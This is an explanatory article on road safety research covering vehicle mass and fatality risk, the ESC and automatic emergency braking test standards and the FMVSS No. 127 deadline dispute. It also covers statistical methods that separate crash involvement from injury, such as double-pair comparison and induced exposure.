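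The exponent is less certain than the shape of the relationship. Evans and Frick (1993), in *Mass ratio and relative driver fatality risk in two-vehicle crashes*, found that moving to a car 1 per cent lighter raised a driver's risk of death, relative to the other driver's, by between 2.7 and 4.3 per cent, depending on factors such as the age of the cars. At a mass ratio of 2, exponents in that range give a risk ratio of about 6 to 20. The data are also old, covering crashes from 1975 to 1998 at the latest, and many of the drivers weren't wearing belts. But *Updated Evaluation of Size and Mass Effects in Front-to-Front Crashes* (2009), which used crashes up to 2006 and included light trucks, still found that weight mattered more than any other vehicle factor, including the stiffness of the front.

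Even within NHTSA's 250-pound band, the risk of death can differ considerably between two cars. By Evans's law, if a 3,400-pound car and a 3,650-pound car collide head-on, the driver of the lighter one is about 29 per cent more likely to die than the other driver. For cars of 2,500 and 2,750 pounds, the figure is about 41 per cent.

Besides mass, the point of impact can make a collision more dangerous for one driver than the other. Evans and Frick found that when the front of one car hits the left side of another of equal mass, the driver of the struck car is about ten times as likely to die as the other driver. This is nearly as large a disadvantage as being in the 1,200 kg car in the head-on example.

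### Separating mass from size

Heavy cars are usually large, and a longer front also protects occupants by giving them more distance over which to slow down in a crash. Death records for ordinary cars therefore can't easily separate the effects of size and mass.

Evans separated the effect of mass from that of size by treating a passenger as cargo. He studied 3,118 fatal head-on crashes between a car carrying a driver and a front passenger and a car carrying only a driver. After he adjusted for the masses of the empty cars, the accompanied driver's risk was 14.5 per cent lower than the lone driver's, give or take 2.3 points. His formula predicted a 17 per cent reduction for 75 kg of fixed cargo. The gap may exist because an unbelted passenger moves about in the crash, but Evans thought the numbers too uncertain to say.

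To divide the effect between the two drivers, he combined the power law with a finding about cars of equal mass. When two such cars collide, each driver's risk is inversely proportional to the cars' mass, so it is half as high in a collision between two 1,800 kg cars as between two 900 kg cars. Momentum can't be the reason, since the delta-vs are the same in both collisions. Evans concluded that the benefit must come from size. His formula for the risk to the driver of Car 1 is

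r₁ = [2,800 / (m₁ + m₂)] × (m₂ / m₁)^1.79

with masses in kilograms and risk measured relative to a crash between two 1,400 kg cars. The part in square brackets stands for the combined size of the cars, and the rest for their masses. On this reckoning, a passenger makes the accompanied driver 7.5 per cent less likely to die and the other driver 8.1 per cent more likely.

The weak step is attributing everything in the square brackets to size. Larger cars may also have had better equipment, and the formula would count any benefit from that equipment as an effect of length.

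NHTSA's *Relationships Between Fatality Risk, Mass, and Footprint in Model Year 2000-2007* (Kahane, 2012) estimated how deaths, including those of pedestrians and people in other vehicles, would change if vehicles became lighter but kept the same footprint, the area between their four wheels. According to Monfort's summary, taking 100 pounds off every vehicle would increase deaths in crashes involving cars under 3,106 pounds by 1.6 per cent, but taking weight off only the heaviest vehicles would not increase deaths. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Assessment of NHTSA's Report "Relationships Between Fatality Risk, Mass, and Footprint"* reports a small reduction in total deaths in an NHTSA scenario that cut the mass of heavier light trucks by 5.2 per cent and that of all other vehicles except lighter cars by 2.6 per cent.

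These estimates come from comparing different models on the road, not the same car at different weights, and a car that is light for its footprint may also differ from its rivals in price, equipment and typical driver. NHTSA also counted deaths per mile driven, which combines the crash involvement rate with the risk of injury in a crash, so light cars could do worse on that measure because they crash more often. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Relationships between vehicle mass, footprint, and societal risk* describes how the Berkeley laboratory separated the two by estimating crashes per mile and then casualties per crash from police reports in 13 states.

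### Weight above the fleet average

The most recent American evidence suggests that extra weight stops helping a vehicle's own occupants at some point. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) covers crashes between two vehicles that were each one to four years old. The average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds. It reports how the number of driver deaths per million registered vehicles per year changed with each additional 500 pounds.

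| Vehicle that gains 500 lb | Its own drivers, below 4,000 lb | Drivers of cars it collides with, below 4,000 lb | Its own drivers, above 4,000 lb | Drivers of cars it collides with, above 4,000 lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV | 13 fewer | 1 more | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

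Monfort, who led the study, attributed the change at 4,000 pounds to differences in weight between colliding vehicles. A light vehicle will probably collide with something heavier, so added weight reduces its disadvantage, while a heavy vehicle already outweighs most of what it hits. IIHS also thinks that better airbags and other protection have reduced the advantage of a large vehicle.

Based on momentum alone, extra mass should still protect people in heavy vehicles. In a crash with a 4,000-pound vehicle at a closing speed of 100 km/h, going from 3,000 to 3,500 pounds lowers a vehicle's delta-v by 3.8 km/h, and going from 5,000 to 5,500 pounds lowers it by 2.3 km/h. If the risk of death rises with delta-v as steeply as Evans's exponent implies, the second change should cut that risk by about 18 per cent. That might prevent very few deaths if few drivers of heavy vehicles die in such crashes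 to begin with. The death rate per registered vehicle also depends on how far people drive and how often they crash, so worse driving or higher mileage could offset a gain in protection. The IIHS figures are therefore good evidence that buyers of very heavy vehicles don't end up safer in two-vehicle crashes, but weaker evidence that the added mass doesn't protect them once a crash happens.

### Whether mass is a safety feature

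People who call mass a safety feature usually have the individual owner in mind. Monfort, for example, writes that battery weight can give electric and hybrid vehicles a safety boost. The evidence supports this for owners whose cars are lighter than average, but it doesn't follow that a country would have fewer deaths if every car were heavier.

Evans's formula can show the difference. Suppose drivers A and B both have 1,400 kg cars, and one or both switch to a 2,000 kg car. The table gives each driver's risk in a head-on crash between them, first if the 2,000 kg car is no larger than the 1,400 kg car, and then if it is larger, as heavier cars usually were in Evans's data.

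| Cars | Mass changes, size doesn't | Mass and size both change |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1,400 kg | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |
| A 2,000 kg, B 1,400 kg | A 0.53, B 1.89 | A 0.43, B 1.56 |
| Both 2,000 kg | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 0.70, B 0.70 |

If only mass changes, driver A nearly halves their own risk by switching to a heavier car, but driver B's risk rises by more than A's falls. B then has a strong reason to switch too, and once both have switched, their risks return to what they were, but both must pay to buy and fuel heavier cars. Extra size, unlike extra mass, helps both drivers, because a longer front on either car gives them more distance to stop in. Evans compares it to putting a very stiff mattress between the cars just before they hit.

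Differences in mass do matter across a fleet. For cars of a given size, the formula gives the lowest total risk when the two masses are equal. Evans calculated that adding 75 kg to both a 900 kg car and an 1,800 kg car would reduce the total risk in a crash between them by 6 per cent, because it brings their mass ratio closer to 1. Taking weight off the heavier car would also narrow the gap, which fits NHTSA's finding that the heaviest vehicles are the ones to lighten.

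Crashes with no second car accounted for more than 40 per cent of the car occupants killed when Evans wrote. Extra mass doesn't lower delta-v against a rigid wall, but a heavy car can push further into something that gives way, without harming anyone in another car. Evans therefore expected added mass to save some lives overall. In collisions between vehicles, the net effect depends on which vehicle gains the weight. By the IIHS figures, adding 500 pounds to a light car saves 17 of its drivers for less than one additional death in the cars it hits, while adding 500 pounds to a heavy pickup saves less than one of its drivers and causes seven additional deaths in the cars it hits.

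## How track tests measure crash avoidance

A crash test starts once a collision has become unavoidable, while a track test of crash avoidance starts a few seconds earlier, when the car may still escape. Engineers set up an emergency, such as a violent swerve or a stationary car ahead, and record whether the car stays under control or avoids the collision. Unlike in a laboratory crash, the result depends on the steering, brakes, tyres, sensors and software all working. Engineers try to remove the driver's influence on the result, and in the American stability test a robot turns the steering wheel.

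### How stability control works

When a car follows a bend without sliding, its yaw rate (how fast it rotates about a vertical axis) equals its speed divided by the radius of the bend. At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the yaw rate is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. An ESC computer uses the steering wheel angle and the car's speed to calculate the yaw rate that matches the driver's steering, then compares it with the reading from a yaw sensor.

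If the sensor reads 17 degrees per second on that bend, the rear tyres are sliding outwards and the car may spin. Engineers call this oversteer. ESC brakes the outer front wheel, and the drag on that side twists the car back into line. If the sensor reads only 6 degrees per second, the front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide, which is understeer. ESC then brakes the inner rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the bend. A driver couldn't do either, because the pedal works all four brakes at once.

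ESC can't give a car more grip than its tires and the road allow. To hold that bend at 72 km/h, a car needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.41 g. On packed snow that allows 0.2 g, no car can hold the bend above about 50 km/h, with or without ESC.

### The sine-with-dwell test

NHTSA introduced its electronic stability control (ESC) rule, FMVSS No. 126, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). The rule combines an equipment definition with a driving test, as NHTSA explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011). The definition matters because a car with very stable handling might pass the driving test without ESC.

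Technicians first measure how strongly the car responds to steering. According to *The Sine with Dwell Test*, a user guide for the vehicle simulation program CarSim, they drive at 80 km/h while the steering wheel turns at 13.5 degrees per second, and note the wheel's angle when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.3 g. This angle is called A in the standard. Because later steering inputs are multiples of A, the test makes a car with slow steering swerve roughly as hard as one with quick steering.

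The robot then swings the wheel one way and back the other, like a driver who dodges an obstacle and returns to the lane. The movement follows one cycle of a sine wave at 0.7 cycles per second, except that the robot holds the wheel at the second extreme for half a second. This pause, called the "dwell", gives the rear of the car time to swing round. The wheel passes through the centre after 0.71 seconds, reaches the second extreme at 1.07 seconds and is straight again at about 1.93 seconds. The robot repeats the manoeuvre with larger and larger steering angles. The last run uses at least 270 degrees and, according to CarSim, at most 300.

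The car has to meet three criteria.

| When | What engineers measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 seconds after steering starts | How far the car has moved sideways | At least 1.83 m for vehicles up to 3,500 kg |
| 1 second after steering ends | Yaw rate, as a share of its peak | At most 35 per cent |
| 1.75 seconds after steering ends | Yaw rate, as a share of its peak | At most 20 per cent |

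The peak in the table is the first one after the steering changes direction. If a car's rotation peaks at 40 degrees per second, it must slow to 14 degrees per second by one second after the wheel is straight, and to 8 after another three-quarters of a second. A car that has started to spin will still be rotating much faster than that.

The test requires a minimum sideways distance because a car could otherwise pass while hardly turning. An ESC system that braked so early that the car went straight on would produce excellent yaw figures, but the driver would hit the obstacle. The requirement applies only to runs with a steering angle of at least 5A, according to the text of the standard in NHTSA (2014).

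NHTSA's laboratory procedure, *Electronic Stability Control Systems*, calls for outriggers, which are side supports that stop a car from rolling over. With some exceptions, the car must pass in every drive mode that leaves the "ESC Off" lamp unlit. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the standard in the normal mode and then weaken ESC in a sport mode without lighting the lamp.

### When automatic braking has to start

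ESC responds to what the car is doing, but AEB also needs information about the road ahead. A camera, a radar or both detect an object, and software estimates its distance and speed and predicts whether the car will hit it. The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds.

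As that time runs down, the system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver doesn't react, it applies the brakes. It also has to help drivers who brake too gently, because FMVSS No. 127 is meant to address crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*).

In *Combining Knowledge and Information*, Bechler, Fehr and colleagues compare the time to collision with the time the car needs to brake. The car can still stop as long as the time to collision is longer. A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so to avoid a stationary object it must start braking while the time to collision is at least v/2a. The figures below assume a deceleration of 0.8 g, which is firm braking on a dry road.

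| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to collision for braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 49 m | 1.8 s |
| 145 km/h | 103 m | 2.6 s |

Real systems need a little longer because brake pressure takes time to build.

High speeds are also difficult because a driver can often still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. Moving 2 metres sideways at 0.5 g takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, while stopping takes longer the faster the car is going. The last chances to brake and to steer therefore come at about the same time at 50 km/h, but at 100 km/h the last chance to brake comes almost a second earlier. Some drivers will be about to change lanes at that point, so the system will brake when no crash was going to happen.

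### What American tests require of AEB

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. To qualify, a system needed only to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In 2024, IIHS replaced those tests with one that runs at higher speeds, up to 70 km/h (about 43 mph), and adds a motorcycle target and a semitrailer to the passenger car target. IIHS also introduced a separate pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night-time runs.

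FMVSS No. 127 is far stricter. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and answered carmakers' objections that November in a second rule of the same title. AEB must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle target at speeds of up to 100 km/h. It must also avoid touching a pedestrian mannequin, both in daylight and in darkness.

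In one of the hardest tests, the test car follows another at 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres behind, and the car in front brakes. At that speed, the test car covers 12 metres in 0.54 seconds, so with a 12-metre gap and both cars braking equally hard, it would have to start braking within 0.54 seconds of the car in front to avoid contact.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wanted NHTSA to relax the standard. Petitioners asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's own research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the variation is as large at 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.8 g but starts 0.15 seconds too late will hit a stationary target at about 29 km/h.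 To make sure a car passes every time, a manufacturer has to set the system to brake earlier than it usually needs to, which makes unwanted braking more likely.

NHTSA refused both requests. One 2023 model had avoided contact at every speed in every scenario, though not on every run in the hardest condition. It cost less than the average new car, and its maker hadn't designed it for the new standard. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests with a stationary target at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for 2024. That is fast progress, but a car has to lose about twice as much energy to stop from 100 km/h as from 70.

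### The dispute over the 2029 deadline

The standard gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers a year longer. The Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, days before the incoming Trump administration ordered a freeze on new regulations. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the next month and that it was still on hold in April 2026. In a 2025 notice, NHTSA postponed the effective date of its November amendments, to 20 March 2025 according to the version reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, but the deadline for carmakers stayed the same.

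On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small-volume manufacturers. The proposal has a public comment period, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. A U.S. House bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would write the 2029 date into law.

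NHTSA extended the compliance deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule because preliminary tests of 2025 models found that AEB still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency fears that manufacturers won't be able to certify some cars in time and so won't be allowed to sell them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak support, since a system can count as AEB if it takes 10 mph off a car's speed in a 25 mph test. To stop from 62 mph, a car has to lose about six times as much energy as it does to stop from 25 mph.

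NHTSA's own arguments from 2024 are a better case against the delay. The agency said it could set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, even if no current car met every requirement. Tests of 2025 models show that the technology isn't ready yet, but they are weaker evidence about what manufacturers could build by 2029.

### One result for the whole vehicle

Suppose a car approaches a stationary target at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its AEB applies full braking 12.3 metres away. On a road where the tyres can manage 0.8 g, the car stops just short of the target. On a wet, polished road where they can manage only 0.4 g, its speed at the target is

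√(13.9² − 2 × 3.92 × 12.3) ≈ 9.8 m/s

or about 35 km/h. The car still has half its original energy. The sensors detected the target at the same distance and the software applied the brakes at the same moment, yet in one case nothing happens and in the other there is a crash. To stop on the slippery road, the car would have had to start braking 24.6 metres away, and the grip of a road is hard to measure before the tyres begin to slip.

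How quickly the brakes build up force also matters. Baumann, Schöneburg and Justen, in *The Vision of a Comprehensive Safety Concept*, describe a driver at 100 km/h who brakes hard 30 metres before an obstacle. With an ordinary panic stop, the car hits at 64 km/h. If the driver reacts at the same point but has brake assist, which gives full braking force from the first second, the car hits at 47 km/h and with 46 per cent less energy.

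An AEB test therefore can't show by itself which part of a car caused a failure. This came up in the dispute over FMVSS No. 127, when NHTSA cited ordinary brake tests as evidence that cars could comply. The Alliance objected that in those tests a person presses the pedal, so the car doesn't have to detect anything. The brake tests do suggest that most cars have strong enough brakes, which is mainly what NHTSA used them for. If a car with such brakes hits the target on a dry track, late detection or cautiously tuned software is the likelier explanation.

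The same sensors can also make a car more crashworthy. Baumann and other Mercedes-Benz engineers describe a seat belt that tightens as emergency braking begins. The passenger slides about 150 mm less far forward before the impact and so is in a better position when the airbag inflates. They note that no standard crash test showed this benefit.

### Conditions outside the test, and braking for nothing

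NHTSA accepts that real road conditions vary in ways a compliance test can't cover efficiently. It accounts for this variation when it estimates how many lives the rule will save, but not when it decides whether a car passes. A car can therefore pass every run and still do badly in heavy rain, which reduces grip and can obscure a camera's view.

The standard requires a car to detect when its crash avoidance system can't meet the standard, for instance because a sensor is blocked, and to light a lamp to warn the driver. Carmakers complained that the rule had no test for this requirement. NHTSA rejected the complaint in 2024, but its 2026 proposal would add a test.

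Automatic braking can also be dangerous when there is nothing to avoid, because the driver behind may not expect a car to stop on an open road. Much of the public evidence comes from trucks. Truckers have reported braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, and some of those trucks had stopped in a traffic lane. The complaints don't show how often this happens, and trucks differ from cars in weight and braking, but cars with cameras or radar pass the same shadows and guardrails.

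FMVSS No. 127 includes two false-activation tests, which can catch a system that reliably brakes needlessly in those two situations but can't establish that false braking is rare. A system that braked without cause once every 20,000 km would almost certainly pass both. If its driver covered 20,000 km a year and faced a real emergency once in ten years, ten of every eleven activations would be false. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and its risks as part of the proposed delay.

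### Safety margin and speed

Good tyres and strong brakes help a car avoid crashes, but they also let its driver go faster. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that can corner at 0.7 g starts to slide at about 94 km/h, and one that can corner at 0.9 g at about 107 km/h. If both drivers take the bend at 70 km/h, the second has a larger margin for error. If each drives at the same fraction of the car's limit, the second goes faster and, if the cars have equal mass, takes 29 per cent more kinetic energy into any crash.

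A car's forward acceleration and top speed don't count in the sine-with-dwell test, and the sideways distance it requires corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of only about 0.33 g, well within the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Drivers also have less opportunity to use ESC and AEB to go faster, because these systems act mainly when a car is sliding or about to hit something. Someone who trusts AEB might still follow the car in front more closely or look at a phone for longer, which a test can't measure if it sets the speed and the gap in advance.

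## Separating crash involvement from injury in road statistics

Road records, unlike track tests, reflect how people drive their own cars. But the simplest figure from them, deaths per registered vehicle, is hard to interpret because it is the product of the distance each vehicle covers, its crashes per kilometre and the deaths per crash.

Suppose owners of Model P drive 10,000 km a year and have one crash per million kilometres, with six deaths per 1,000 crashes. Owners of Model Q drive 20,000 km a year and have two crashes per million kilometres, with three deaths per 1,000 crashes. In one year, a million Ps have 10,000 crashes and 60 deaths, and a million Qs have 40,000 crashes and 120 deaths. Q has twice as many deaths per car as P, although its crashes are half as deadly.

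Q's higher crash rate might come from poor brakes or from young drivers, and the death rate can't show which. Drivers also affect the number of deaths per crash, because some are frail, some don't wear seat belts and some crash at high speed. This is probably why the Nova and the Corolla, which were almost the same car, had such different death rates in Kahane's study.

### Double-pair comparison

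The main American source on road deaths is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of crashes in which someone died within 30 days, so it omits crashes that everyone survived. *Gender, age, and alcohol effects on survival* (Evans, 2004) gives the example of drivers who were alone in a single-vehicle crash. All the women and men recorded in such crashes died, because a driver who survived isn't in FARS. The data on these drivers therefore can't show whether women or men are more likely to survive the same impact.

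Evans's solution, double-pair comparison, uses a second person in the car to gauge how severe the crash was. To compare female and male drivers aged about 40, he chose cars in which the front passenger was a man aged 16 to 24 and nobody wore a seat belt.

| Driver | Drivers who died | Passengers who died | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 38–42 | 90 | 36 | 2.500 |
| Man aged 38–42 | 244 | 133 | 1.835 |

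Dividing 2.500 by 1.835 gives about 1.36, so by this estimate a woman is 36 per cent more likely than a man to die from the same impact.

The number of crashes cancels out of each ratio. If a group of drivers has N crashes, and in each one the driver dies with probability p and the passenger with probability q, the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths is Np/Nq, or p/q. If men crashed ten times as often, both numbers in their row would be ten times as large and the ratio would stay the same. Crashes that both people survive add nothing to either count, so it doesn't matter that FARS omits them.

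One pairing gives only a rough estimate, so Evans repeated the calculation with eight kinds of passenger. The combined estimate of the extra risk for 40-year-old women was about 20 per cent, plus or minus 8 percentage points. For drivers and passengers aged 20 to 35, in cars and light trucks and on motorcycles, it was 28 per cent, plus or minus 3 points.

Researchers can estimate two groups' relative crash involvement from death counts if they know how the groups differ in their risk of dying in a given crash. In 2001, 3.4 times as many 20-year-old men as 20-year-old women died as drivers. Since a woman is 28 per cent more likely than a man to die in the same crash, this ratio understates the men's relative involvement. Evans multiplied 3.4 by 1.28 and concluded that the men were about 4.4 times as likely to be in a potentially lethal crash.

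The method assumes that the passenger is equally likely to die whoever is driving. If men tended to carry younger passengers, who survive more often, the men's ratio would be too high and the extra risk to women would seem too small. Evans therefore matched passengers by age, sex and belt use. He also analysed rural and urban crashes separately, because urban crashes are about a quarter as likely to be fatal, and the results agreed. Evans and Gerrish instead compared the two drivers in collisions between a man and a woman, and found an extra risk to women of 22 per cent, give or take 9.

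Evans thought women's extra risk was physiological, because it hardly varied between vehicles, seats or periods. Later NHTSA estimates count against at least part of that explanation, since they put the extra risk at only 5.8 per cent, give or take 3.8, in vehicles with certain newer protections. The method may well have measured the extra risk correctly in older vehicles, but much of it seems to have depended on the vehicles.

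Double-pair comparison works well for measuring the effect of a person's age or seat belt use, but less well for measuring the effect of a car's structure. If a stronger cabin halves the risk to both the driver and the passenger, both death counts halve and the ratio between them doesn't change. To measure that kind of protection, researchers have to compare people in different cars.

### Induced exposure

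To measure crash avoidance, researchers need to know how often cars crash relative to the distance they drive, but police don't record the distance driven by cars that didn't crash. The induced exposure method instead estimates time on the road by counting crashes that the feature under study can't affect. For example, ESC can't prevent a car stopped at a red light from being hit from behind, so the number of such crashes gives a rough idea of how much time cars with and without ESC spend in traffic.

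Here is an invented example.

| | Loss-of-control crashes | Hit from behind while stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without ESC | 120 | 300 | 0.40 |
| Cars with ESC | 60 | 250 | 0.24 |

The cars with ESC had half as many loss-of-control crashes as the cars without it, but they also seem to have been on the road less, so it is fairer to compare the ratios. The ratio for cars with ESC was 0.24, which is 40 per cent lower than the 0.40 for cars without it.

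The accuracy of the result depends on the choice of comparison crashes. Suppose the second row described cars with AEB instead, and sudden braking caused 25 more of them to be hit from behind. The ratio would fall to 60/275, or about 0.22, and AEB would seem to prevent 45 per cent of the relevant crashes when the true figure was still 40. Counting only rear impacts to cars that had been stationary for some time would reduce this error.

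People may also drive cars with ESC in different places from cars without it. Rear impacts happen mostly in traffic queues, while many loss-of-control crashes happen on country bends. If city drivers bought most of the cars with ESC, those cars would have many rear impacts and few skids even if ESC did nothing. Researchers can limit this problem by comparing cars of the same model built just before and just after it got ESC, since its buyers probably didn't change much.

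If loss of control accounts for 15 per cent of crashes and electronic stability control (ESC) prevents 40 per cent of those, it prevents 6 per cent of all crashes.

### How Monash and Folksam rate cars

Monash University's crashworthiness ratings, which come from police records in Australia and New Zealand, give the risk that a driver in a crash dies or goes into hospital. In *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data*, Newstead, Rampollard and colleagues (2022) first estimate the risk that a driver in a crash is injured, and then the risk that an injured driver dies or goes into hospital. If 20 per cent of a model's drivers are injured and 15 per cent of those die or go into hospital, the rating is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 drivers per 100 crashes. Both steps use logistic regression, which can adjust for factors such as the driver's age and the speed limit at the crash site.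 Because the steps are separate, data from a police force that records only injury crashes can still be used for the second step, though not for the first.

According to Monash University's *2025 Used Car Safety Ratings reveal safest second-hand vehicles* (2025), drivers of 2023 models are 43 per cent less likely to die or be seriously injured in a crash than drivers of 2001 models. The ratings cover crashes from 1987 to 2023 and draw on records of 9.5 million vehicles.

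Differences between individual models are less certain. eDriving's *New ratings show safe affordable cars within reach for NSW drivers* quotes a New South Wales transport official as saying that a driver in the lowest-rated vehicle is more than 15 times as likely to die or be seriously injured as one in the safest car in the same crash. These two vehicles are the extremes of a list of 561 models built over four decades. Chance errors are likely to have made the worst model look a little worse than it is and the best a little better, so the true gap is probably smaller. Monash publishes confidence limits for its estimates, and for buyers it sorts vehicles into five equal groups, which gives less weight to small differences.

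Monash rates crash avoidance in another way, by estimating how far the systems fitted to each model, such as ESC and AEB, reduce its risk of crashing (Rampollard, Keall and colleagues, 2025, *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data*). It then combines this estimate with protection in an overall rating. The 2022 edition shows some of the steps. The researchers count the crashes that each system could affect, estimate the share it prevents, and express this as a share of all crashes. More than one system could affect the same crash, so adding the shares together would count some prevented crashes twice.

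Basing a model's avoidance rating on its equipment keeps its drivers' behavior out of the rating, so a sports car doesn't lose marks because reckless people buy it. But such a rating misses differences between carmakers' automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems, which can be large on a test track.

Folksam, the Swedish insurer, compares the two cars in the same collision. Suppose that in collisions between a certain model and other cars, both drivers are injured 100 times, only the model's driver 150 times and only the other driver 250 times. The relative risk for the model's driver is

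R = (100 + 150) / (100 + 250) ≈ 0.71

or 29 per cent below that of the drivers it collides with. Folksam combines a ratio of this kind with the risk that injuries lead to death or lasting impairment.

Both cars are in the collision even if bad driving caused it, so the model's crash rate doesn't affect the ratio, R. But R depends on the cars' weights, so without a correction for mass, a heavy car would score better because of the harm it does to others.

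### When the mix of crashes changes

Preventing mild crashes raises the injury risk per crash, even if protection stays the same. If 800 of 1,000 crashes are mild, with a 2 per cent chance of serious injury, and 200 are severe, with a 20 per cent chance, they cause 16 + 40 = 56 serious injuries, or 5.6 per 100 crashes. If all the mild crashes were prevented, serious injuries would fall to 40, but the rate would rise to 20 per 100 crashes.

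If a new system prevents half of the mild crashes, the total falls to 8 + 40 = 48, but the risk per crash rises to 8 per cent because there are now only 600 crashes.

The usual remedy is to compare like with like. In this example the risk is still 2 per cent in a mild crash and 20 per cent in a severe one, so protection hasn't changed. If an analyst wants a single figure, they can apply the new cars' risks to the old mix of crashes:

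0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

To separate crash involvement from injury, researchers need to know how severe each crash was. Police reports rarely give delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash, so researchers often have to estimate severity from the speed limit, the type of crash or whether a vehicle needed a tow.

Even when researchers measure severity well, they can miss a real benefit. Suppose AEB prevents none of the original 1,000 crashes but slows the cars enough to turn 100 severe crashes into mild ones. The 900 mild crashes and 100 severe ones then cause 18 + 20 = 38 serious injuries, almost a third fewer than before. But the crash rate and the risk of serious injury at each level of severity are unchanged, so a study that reported only those two figures would find no improvement. Researchers can detect the benefit by also counting serious injuries per kilometre.

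### Model years 2000 and 2008

Glassbrenner (2012), in *An Analysis of Recent Improvements to Vehicle Safety*, modelled both dimensions for NHTSA. She defined crash avoidance as the probability that a vehicle covers 100,000 miles, about eight years of driving, without a crash, and crashworthiness as the probability that someone in a crash has injuries no worse than a chosen level.

No database shows which cars went 100,000 miles without crashing, so she estimated the crash rate from police reports, a travel survey and registrations. If CR is the average number of crashes per 100,000 miles, the chance of having none is approximately

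e^(−CR)

The average rate in 2008 was 0.34, which gives a 29 per cent chance of at least one crash.

Glassbrenner estimated that the chance of a crash in a car driven as new fell from 30 per cent for model year 2000 to 25 per cent for model year 2008. The chance of escaping a crash uninjured rose from 79 to 82 per cent. Multiplying the chance of a crash by the chance of injury in a crash gives a simplified combined measure.

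| | 2000 car | 2008 car |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash in 100,000 miles | 30% | 25% |
| Chance of injury in a crash | 21% | 18% |
| Chance of both | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The combined risk fell by about 29 per cent. Better avoidance alone would have reduced it to 5.25 per cent and better protection alone to 5.4 per cent, so the two contributed about equally. Glassbrenner proposed such a combined measure, which she called "travel worthiness", but didn't calculate it. The multiplication above ignores people who crash more than once. Allowing for them gives combined risks of about 7.2 and 5.0 per cent, which is nearly the same proportional fall.

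The avoidance figure depends on a debatable choice to compare cars of the same age in different calendar years. A new 2000 car was on the road in about 2000 and a new 2008 car in about 2008, so the comparison includes whatever else changed in those years. If roads improved or people drove more carefully, that effect is counted as an improvement in the cars. Glassbrenner also tried comparing cars of different ages in the same calendar year, although older cars have different drivers, and newer vehicles came out as less safe. She had good reason to reject that result, since crash rates clearly varied with a car's age in a way that better technology couldn't explain. Still, the estimate changes direction with the method, so it is much weaker evidence than it appears to be in the table.

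The protection estimate takes account of belt use, alcohol, age, sex, type of vehicle and type of crash. Without the adjustment for belt use, newer cars would have looked more protective than they were, because more people wore belts each year from 2000 to 2008. But the model has no real measure of crash severity, and the 82 per cent matches Glassbrenner's estimate for belted women aged 25 to 65 in cars with sober drivers, so it may not apply to everyone.

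Glassbrenner's results for rollovers look like a real case of a changing mix of crashes. Each new model year had about 6 per cent fewer rollovers per mile, compared with 3 per cent fewer crashes of other kinds. But averaged over all the groups of occupants in her model, the chance of dying if the car rolled over was 10 per cent higher in 2008 cars than in 2000 cars. Glassbrenner suggested that the remaining rollovers may have been more severe. A car that avoids rolling over may also hit something head-on instead, which moves the crash into another category. She didn't test whether the rise was statistically significant, and the model fitted rollovers badly, so the rise may not be real.

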